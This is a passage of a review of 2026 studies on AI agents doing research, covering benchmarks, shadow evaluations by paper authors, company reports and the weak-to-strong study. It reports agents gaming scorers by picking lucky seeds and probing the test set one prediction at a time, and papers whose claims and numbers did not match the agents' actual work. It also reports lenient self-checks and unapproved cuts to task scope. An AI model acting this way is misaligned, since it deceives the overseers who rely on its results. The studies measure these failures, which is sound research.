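- On working out what a pronoun refers to, an agent fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 in the standard way and scored 0.88. The published 0.85 dates from 2020 and used an older kind of model.
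- On forecasting demand for shared rides, an agent trained a small recurrent network on the data and cut the error from 1.185 to 1.153. The published model was a general forecaster that had never trained on that dataset.

All four are competent uses of known techniques, like most of the improvements on scientific benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tried very hard to beat some of these results.

Fewer than 60% of all runs produced a valid submission, and the average normalised score was 24.1%, where 0% is the worst valid result and 100% is the published one. Lupidi and colleagues measure progress by the logarithm of the remaining error, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. If the worst result were 50% accuracy and the published one 95%, an agent with 90% accuracy would score 70%, compared with 89% on a linear scale. The average is low partly because of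 this strict scale and partly because every failed run counts as zero.

### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on training algorithms

The agents in these tests run on models that have since been replaced. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents' task is to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories, which all use different kinds of algorithm. An agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to edit the code, and can test its ideas with a quick approximate measure. The edited code then runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours without the agent, and a fixed program scores the resulting model. The agent can't submit a model it has already trained.

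The scale runs from 0 for a model that has learned nothing, through 0.1 for the repository's algorithm, to 1 for a perfect result. In one task, the agent removes about 70% of a language model's weights and tries to keep its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its best possible value is 1. The repository's algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4. An agent that lowers this to 16.2 has reduced the logarithm of the perplexity by 30%, so it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

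Chi and colleagues made 290 attempts with six models at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score across all attempts was 0.166. Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191 and Kimi K3 0.174. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent left the repository with a worse algorithm than before, or with none that worked.

These averages understate how well the agents did, because a perfect score is out of reach on most of the tasks. In one task, the agent fine-tunes a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would have to solve every problem in a hard programming test for the agent to score 1. The model solves 12.7% of the problems with the original algorithm and 13.8% with the best agent's. A human expert would also score close to 0.1 on this task. The share of attempts that beat the original algorithm and the spread of scores across tasks are better measures. No attempt scored above 0.21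 on six of the ten tasks. The large gains came from the other four: pruning, image generation, preference training and a puzzle game.

Chi and colleagues then had a language model sort the code changes. Of the 263 submissions whose changes it could classify, 141 changed only how training ran, such as its length, its learning rate or the choice of saved version. The other 122 also changed how the model learned, through the loss, the update rule, the training signal or the data. This second group averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first. Stronger models made the second kind of change more often, so part of the gap may be due to the models rather than the changes. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned was 8% at the lowest level of reasoning effort and 64% at the highest.

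The most successful change came in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The repository's code trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, and the model solved 17% of the test boards. Several agents dropped reinforcement learning, generated boards in bulk, used a solver to find the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. Some of the resulting models solved every test board. Imitating an expert is an old technique, and it worked here because a program can calculate the right move, which isn't possible for most problems that people train language models on. AI4AI-Bench still gives it full marks because it scores each new algorithm only on the task the agent wrote it for. Without Sokoban, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to 0.205.

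## Answering open research questions without a fixed measure of success

An open research question has no verifier, so people have to judge an agent's answer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported shadow evaluations based on two papers, in which an author of each paper acted as the judge.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. In one, a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute investigates whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that developers can measure and control. Training a model on cheerful text changes its weights, and the difference between the new and old weights can serve as a "cheerful" direction. If such directions are independent, a developer could combine them. The usual alternative, activation steering, changes the model's intermediate values while it runs rather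 than its weights. The agent had to find a method that works on the weights, show whether the traits combine, and test their effect on a behaviour it had not trained the model to show.

The other question, from a group at the University of Toronto, concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. It reads labelled and unlabelled rows together and fills in the missing labels in one pass, with no further training. If the unlabelled rows differ from the labelled ones, its accuracy can drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, such as a rescaled column, without knowing the correct labels for the unlabelled rows. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

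Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with the goal of writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had five days, later extended to six, and $3,000 of credit for language model calls. It also had GPUs for experiments and open web access. It could delegate work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

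The authors gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although he said those particular signals do fail in his experience. The agent recommended an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. The alarm reached an AUROC of 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1). Nguyen thought the alarm largely repeated two published methods.

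The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, got reviews through websites and email, and typeset complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the cause. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but none did. The twelve who estimated the chance of a weak accept or better gave a median of 30%.

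### The personas run, hour by hour

The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried only one, saw some encouraging results and settled on it after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this haste in pilot runs, so they had barred the agent from starting to write for 48 hours. However, a subagent could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

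The agent wanted to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training. An early test found no such effect, so it made the negative result its subject instead. It replicated that result on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family. Its internal reviewer then gave the draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for, and one of them, a comparison with a rival steering method given the same training budget, overturned the paper's main claim.

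The agent still declared the paper finished, though it rated the work below a weak accept. Given another 24 hours, it spent nine of them testing a new method on three GPUs. When the method failed, the agent recorded the result and stopped, having used just over a third of its $3,000 budget.

### Five ways the research failed

Kirgis and colleagues used the logs of both runs to identify five recurring problems. One was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. It had trained the model on text typical of those traits, so a high count could mean only that the model had learned the vocabulary. David Africa, the reviewer, found the measure weak and possibly circular.

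The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination, mostly by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Africa noted that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the traits were hand-picked, but listed them alongside minor ones. The internal reviewer never accepted a draft across fifteen rounds of revision, but both agents gave weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

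A researcher whose approach keeps failing can also start again, but neither agent did so. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it began to argue that the detector it was supposed to build could not exist. The experiment's design may have contributed to this, since the agent had to produce a paper and had no option to report that it had none. The agent could have given a subagent the original question without the history of failures, but agents rarely used subagents that way.

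Poor awareness of resources made this worse. Both agents could check their spending and the time at any moment, yet both left more than half of their credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. An agent can edit and rerun far more in seven hours than a person can, but this one did not plan accordingly.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for refine.ink, the best of the reviewing tools, but one never used it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to how the scaffold condenses older text when the model's memory fills up. The GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent in PostTrainBench seems to have broken a rule for the same reason.

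### How much two rejections can show

The sample is only two papers and five runs, including two pilots without extended reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not apply to other kinds of AI research, such as small extensions of existing work. An expert needs days to do the detailed grading, so a large sample is hard to obtain.

The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues say that the papers were still unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews, along with the papers and logs they could make public. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Several criticisms are easy to check without trusting the reviewers. For example, the personas paper had 16 references and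 no charts of its results in the main text, while the human version had 52 references and 15 figures.

A harder problem is that the authors did not review a human attempt under the same limits. They had spent months on their own papers, and a good doctoral student might also fail to produce an acceptable one in six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that time was not the constraint, because the agents left resources unused and were criticized mainly for their choices. That makes lack of time an unlikely explanation for the failures, but it doesn't show how often people would succeed under those limits.

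The scaffold could also be to blame. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. Yet the two papers were similarly poor. To test this more directly, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset with a natural shift, while the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it too ran underpowered experiments, made no new contribution and reported a negative result. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. A better scaffold might still help, but the failures aren't limited to one model or scaffold.

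### AI-written papers that passed peer review

Two other AI systems have done better with reviewers who did not know who had written the papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one of them, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, generated three manuscripts that went to double-blind review at a 2025 ICLR workshop. Only one scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

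The company Intology reported a more impressive result for its system Zochi, whose paper was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research. The paper describes a method of searching for conversations that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Kirgis and colleagues describe the human role once as preparing the manuscript and once as also including internal review and the reply to reviewers. They don't report how many Zochi papers were submitted, so its acceptance rate is unknown.

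The number of submissions matters because producing another paper costs little. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one acceptance to announce. Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of that year's papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

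These acceptances show that an AI system, with some human help, can produce a paper that satisfies reviewers. They are consistent with the shadow evaluations, because the systems could choose questions that suited them, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to answer questions that someone else had chosen. An author who has worked on a question for months is also harder to satisfy than a reviewer with a few hours.

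### Follow-up papers on scientists' terms

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger test, in which scientists wrote down their standards before seeing any AI-written paper. The ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. About half have no single number to improve. In one, for example, the agent has to decide which experiments would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

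The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of what the follow-up must achieve. It has web access, no time limit, and up to five relaunches if it stops too soon. Six of the problems come with a server of eight H200 GPUs. A submission is valid only if it meets every condition in three groups:

- Integrity: for example, every number in the paper must match the records of the experiments.
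- Completeness: the paper, code and required records are all there.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the scientific standard that the scientist set.

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. For each agent, the table shows the share of individual conditions it met, with completeness and sufficiency combined, and how many of its 15 papers met every integrity condition.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers that passed on integrity |
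|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The score of zero comes partly from the all-or-nothing rule. If a task had 40 conditions and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them about once in 1,000 attempts. Some conditions are clerical, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the final tests. If the pass mark were 90% of the conditions in a group, GPT-6 Astra would pass on sufficiency in four of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would each pass in three. Nobody has carried out these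 follow-ups, so it is unclear how many of the standards a human team could meet.

The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8 failed on integrity, although Kirgis and colleagues found no significant deception by the same model. They looked for hidden or misrepresented results that made a paper more convincing, whereas one mismatch between paper and code is enough to fail the integrity check here. The main agent in their study also had instructions to check its subagents' work, and it caught five false reports before they reached a paper.

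Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work leniently in 58. In one, Fable 5 planned to test four types of model component at two settings but left one setting out of the program that launched the experiments. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned experiments never ran. In 34 submissions the agent recognised a problem and wrote it up instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method missed the efficiency target and did worse on three new materials, but then started writing the paper. In 21 submissions the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission.

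GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and also came first, so its lead is less certain than the agents' general failure, which included its own papers. To check the grades, the original scientists reviewed papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written each. They made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goal, and the automatic grades matched all of them. The grades also matched 64% of the broader criticisms of scientific quality that the conditions covered. This is good evidence that the judge detects the kind of failure it was built to find, but no paper succeeded, so the check can't show whether it would also detect a success.

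### Single steps in a human-led project

Agents do better when a researcher keeps control of the project and asks for one piece of work at a time. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on 75 such requests, taken from researchers' recorded sessions with agents. A typical request is to repair a failed training script or revise part of a paper, and none of them poses an open question. The agent gets a summary of earlier decisions that still apply and the project's files as they stood when the researcher made the request, including outdated versions and failed attempts. A hidden checklist of about 16 items per task determines the score.

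GPT-6.1 Sol met every item in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%. The other five models ranged from 25.8% to 39.6%. Most failing runs missed only a few items. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, met 92.7% of items on average. It ran in Codex and the other models ran in Claude Code, so the scaffold may account for part of its lead.

Many of the missed items depended on the project's history. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of runs when Lin and colleagues counted only the requested deliverables and general professional standards. Adding the requirements that came from earlier decisions and existing files lowered their pass rates to 40%, 32% and 28%, respectively. In one task, the agent had to restart training for a program that matches photographs to 3D scans. Two attempts restarted it, so both would have passed a test that checked only whether training resumed.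 But one had changed how the program measured distance and overlap, so it no longer followed the method in the reference paper.

The table shows how often the seven models, on average, met all of a task's items for one stage of research.

| Stage | All items met | Items per task |
|---|---|---|
| Data and software environment | 86% | 2.3 |
| Survey of the literature | 78% | 4.3 |
| Code | 71% | 6.8 |
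| Analysis | 71% | 2.7 |
| Writing | 62% | 8.6 |
| Design of experiments | 59% | 6.5 |
| Running experiments | 57% | 5.2 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that strength in coding doesn't ensure strength in research. A stage with more checklist items gives an agent more chances to fail, which could explain why setting up data and software looks easiest. It can't explain why agents score lower on designing and running experiments than on coding, since those stages have slightly fewer items per task. The result fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents' code worked but their experiments did not settle the question. An AI judge scored the checklists. Two other AI judges agreed with each other on 93% of items in a subset of the tasks, but the AI judges have not yet been compared with human graders.

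### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

AI companies use agents in much the same way, on steps of projects that people direct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics (Fortune, 2026). The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own questions and work with less supervision.

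By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. The rate of human intervention is more informative, because running time doesn't measure useful results. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Frequent intervention fits the definition of an intern who works "under human direction", but that definition includes tasks lasting several days, and the figure covers tasks of at most one working day.

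OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring had grown noticeably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. People still set priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up a system.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on how they applied the term "leads", and outsiders can't check it against the underlying work.

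The company's figure for code is much higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes up half of a research project and agents make it ten times as fast. The project then speeds up by a factor of only 1.8, and even instant coding could not do better than 2, because people would still have to do the other half at their old speed.

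## Why performance falls as more is left to the agent

Agents now reproduce published results almost without error when they have the authors' working code. But in the shadow evaluations and the follow-up papers, no agent wrote a paper that met the standard of the scientists who set the question. Between these extremes, performance seems to decline steadily as agents take over more decisions, though part of that decline may come from how researchers measure it.

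### Scores without a common unit

A medal rate of 65%, a rubric score of 59% and a reviewer's 2 out of 6 can't be converted into one another. The human baseline also changes, from Kaggle contestants with older tools to researchers who had spent months on the question, so an agent of constant ability would look weaker against the researchers. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that leave current agents room to improve.

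*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 39 papers by Claude Code averaged 5.45 on a review score called SAR, close to the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But SAR barely separates accepted human papers, which averaged 5.59, from rejected ones, which averaged 5.34. That gap of 0.25 is smaller than the standard deviation among Claude Code's own papers, which was 0.70, so the score can't show that an agent's paper deserves publication.

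### Holding the model fixed

Following one model across benchmarks removes the differences between models, though not those in scaffold and budget. Claude Opus 4.6 appears in many of the tests:

| Benchmark | Task | Result for Opus 4.6 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, revised | run the authors' code | 39 of 39 tasks | the published result |
| AutoLab | improve working code | 0.68 | an expert's solution scores 0.5 or 1, depending on the task |
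| PostTrainBench | turn a base model into an assistant | 36% of the gap closed | the official models |
| AGENT4SCI | improve a published model | below the baseline on 2 of 20 benchmarks | the published model, as reproduced |
| MLS-Bench | invent a method | 36.0 | 42.6 for the best human methods |

Opus 4.6 usually beat the published model in AGENT4SCI but usually fell short of the best human methods in MLS-Bench. Many of the AGENT4SCI baselines may have been weaker than those methods, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that inventing a method is harder.

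Comparisons are more informative when the model and the problem stay fixed and only what the agent receives changes. In CORE-Bench's 2024 test, the same agent solved 60% of the tasks when it had the code's output and 21% when it had to run the code itself. Descriptions of the original method raised the average score in ResearchGym but lowered it in InnovatorBench, so leaving the choice of method to the agent does not consistently lower performance.

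It is well established that performance falls when agents have to get code to run themselves, but doubtful that it falls when they have to choose a method. The largest apparent drop occurs when agents aren't given a measure of success, but the comparisons behind it are the weakest.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that research takes more steps, and errors accumulate. In the model described in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), an agent that gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability 1 − ε completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls to one half at about *n* = 0.69/ε. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that errs on 0.1% has the same chance at 693 steps. If this explanation is right, agents need only a lower error rate to do research. They should also fail at long projects even when they have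 a clear score, and do well when someone divides the project into short tasks.

Agents may instead depend on fast, exact feedback. An agent with a score can recover from bad ideas because it can identify and drop them. It can measure a kernel's running time within moments, but nobody can measure a paper's contribution that quickly or exactly. If so, an agent should do well on a long research problem that has a quick, trustworthy score, even if it has to find the method itself, and should struggle with even a short problem that has no score.

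Agents may also fall short because of poor judgement. A score is of limited use to an agent that doesn't know which experiment would settle the question or what a result shows. Lyu and colleagues favour this explanation for the MLS-Bench results. They conclude that agents lack the scientific insight to plan, validate and scale up their claims, and that more search, computing power or context doesn't solve the problem by itself. If so, different runs and different models should make the same mistakes, and advice from an experienced researcher should help a lot.

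Finally, agents may have all the necessary skills but apply them inconsistently. If so, a few attempts at an open question should succeed, the same agent should fail in different ways from run to run, and a good way of picking the best run would prevent much of the fall in performance.

### A long research problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), describes a direct test of the feedback explanation at Anthropic. The problem is how people could supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a stand-in, a small language model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers,

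(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the accuracy of the small model, *c* is the accuracy of the large model after training on correct labels, and *s* is its accuracy after training with the method under test. If *w* is 60%, *c* is 80% and a method reaches 75%, it scores 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 worked on it for five days without a prescribed workflow, each in an isolated workspace but sharing findings and code. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, and the agents' best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

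Some of the agents' methods went well beyond adjusting settings. One, which scored 0.75, looks at how the large model represents each example internally. It checks whether similar examples have the same label, among other signs that the label is right, and trains on the half of the examples that do best on these checks. Wen and colleagues call this idea alien, but most of the others simple and intuitive.

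The human figure is a weak baseline. The two researchers were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones, and at eight hours a day they would have worked 112 hours between them, compared with the agents' 800. They also helped the agents by giving each a different, loosely worded research direction. A second team of nine agents without directions improved more slowly and finished lower because its members soon settled on the same few approaches. The agents therefore relied partly on human judgement.

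The 0.97 is also partly inflated. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set guided their choices. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

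The transfer tests give a better idea of what the agents found. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, allowing only hyperparameter changes. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough.

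Even with these deductions, the result supports the feedback explanation. Opus 4.6 made rapid progress here with no limit on tests, whereas it fell short of the human methods in MLS-Bench, which allowed three tests per task.

### Ten failures and a human comparison

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test with a stricter design. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

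As in MLS-Bench, the score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know there was another benchmark. A monitor checked their code before each run and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data.

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

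Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, and received 30 covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and all had published on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is a serious handicap under this scoring rule. An agent could see which benchmark was holding its score at zero and fix the problem, while a human idea with the same fault stayed at zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' result is also partly luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

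Another of their experiments is better evidence about judgement. In 30 runs, the agents had to try a human idea first but could later abandon it, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. If agents mainly lacked a sense of which direction to take, the human ideas should have helped. But both groups had read the same literature survey, which may already have given them most of the direction they needed.

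The agents also stayed close to that literature. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from an earlier paper. Under a rule that accepted only novel proposals, the agents produced more unusual methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In open-ended conversations, however, these methods did much better on one failure and worse on another.

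The side effects may be larger than the phrase "preserving general capability" suggests. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The check for side effects detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Opus 4.8 also worked on the shadow evaluations, which makes these two studies the closest available comparison between research with a score and research without one. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model calls and produced methods that held up on hidden tests. The agent that studied personality traits spent a little over $1,000, and its paper was rejected.

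The tasks differ in more than the missing score. Improving on an untrained model is easier than writing a publishable paper. The alignment agents could also discard about 150 attempts per failure, and they never had to argue that their evidence supported a claim. People had already defined each failure, selected the benchmarks and read samples of the questions and answers by hand, which is the part of the work that Kirgis and colleagues left to the agent.

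### Can agents build the score themselves?

If agents need a score, they could try to construct one for a research question that lacks it. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October. An agent has three hours, $100 for its own thinking and another $100 for trial runs to build a cheap test of other language models. The test must contain at least 100 automatically graded questions covering coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers then freeze the test, run it on 13 models, and compare the results with those from 14 established benchmarks. The agent has seen reference scores for only four of the models and six of the benchmarks.

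The clearest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that the new test ranks in the same order as the established benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. The established benchmarks rank some pairs differently from one another, so no test with a single score for each area could exceed 91% agreement.

| Designer of the test | Coding | Office work | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
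| Grok 4.7 | 72% | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 68% | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 65% |
| Sample of public questions | 75% | 60% | 69% | 68% |

For the last row, people chose 16 public sources and set how many questions to take from each, and a program drew 120 questions at random. This simple method did better on coding than any agent, though it covers 12 of the 13 models. On those 12 models, only four of the eight agents with complete results beat it overall.

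Some of the agents' tests cut off models' answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's short coding checks were so easy that nearly every model scored close to the maximum. Grok put almost all the weight for office work on six of its 20 questions because those weights reproduced the scores it had been shown. Equal weights would have matched the benchmarks' score levels better. The agents used their trial runs to repair broken questions and grading code, so they can debug a test, but they were worse at judging which questions would reveal a difference between models.

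An agent that relied on the best of these tests to choose between two models would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. Choosing between two versions of its own method would probably be harder, since the 13 models differ widely. Each agent made only one attempt, and no human expert worked under the same limits, so the results don't show how far agents are behind people.

### Does length predict failure?

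METR measures how long skilled people need for each of 228 software tasks and how often an AI agent completes it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so agents are getting better at long tasks.

The time a human needs for these tasks is a good overall guide to their difficulty, but an uneven one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the agents. Increasing an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

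A falling success rate also doesn't show that errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failure per minute on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half. It completes 63% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of one-hour tasks. The failure rate calculated from these averages drops from 4.6% per minute over the first ten minutes to 1.6% after that, because the longer tasks the agent completes are almost all of the easier kind. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that many different patterns of failure within a task produce the same curve of success rate against task length.

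If the chance of failure per minute is constant within each task, four runs of a task should all succeed as often as one run of a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for one success. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

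Repeated runs of the same task therefore agree more often than they would if the agent made random errors at a constant rate. One possible reason is that the risk of failure rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. Another is that some tasks are too hard for the agent for reasons unrelated to how long they take people. Zhao points out that separating the two explanations would require experiments with the same task at several lengths. METR's tasks are also all scored by a program, so they don't test how agents perform when they have to decide what counts as success.

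Outside METR's tasks, the link between length and failure is looser:

- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating ordinary computer programs, classes 76% of the tasks that are hard for people as hard for agents too, but also 44% of the ones people find easy.
- *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures length by a reference solution and finds that eight models did worse on longer tasks. It warns that those tasks may also involve more searching or stricter constraints.
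- *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may be the result of errors rather than their cause.

On research tasks, task length alone predicts outcomes poorly. Opus 4.6 had at most 20 actions per task in MLS-Bench and fell short of the human methods, but it worked for days on the weak-to-strong problem and did well. In the shadow evaluations, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project, which is too early for a long accumulation of small errors to be the cause. Length still seems to have some effect when the goal is fixed, since medal rates are lower in longer Kaggle competitions.

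The length explanation can account for the weak-to-strong result only when combined with the feedback explanation. The agents in that study did not have to get hundreds of steps right in a row. Each experiment took a couple of hours at most, and a failed one wasted only the time spent on it. Having a score divides a long project into short attempts, which keeps errors from accumulating.

### Which explanations fit best

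Unreliability explains part of the gap between models on engineering tasks. In the AutoLab study by Li and colleagues, the gap between the strongest and weakest models roughly halved when models were scored on their best of three runs instead of their average. But on the CUDA tasks it stayed about the same (0.403 on average scores and 0.414 on best scores), so the weaker models could not reach the better solutions in three tries.

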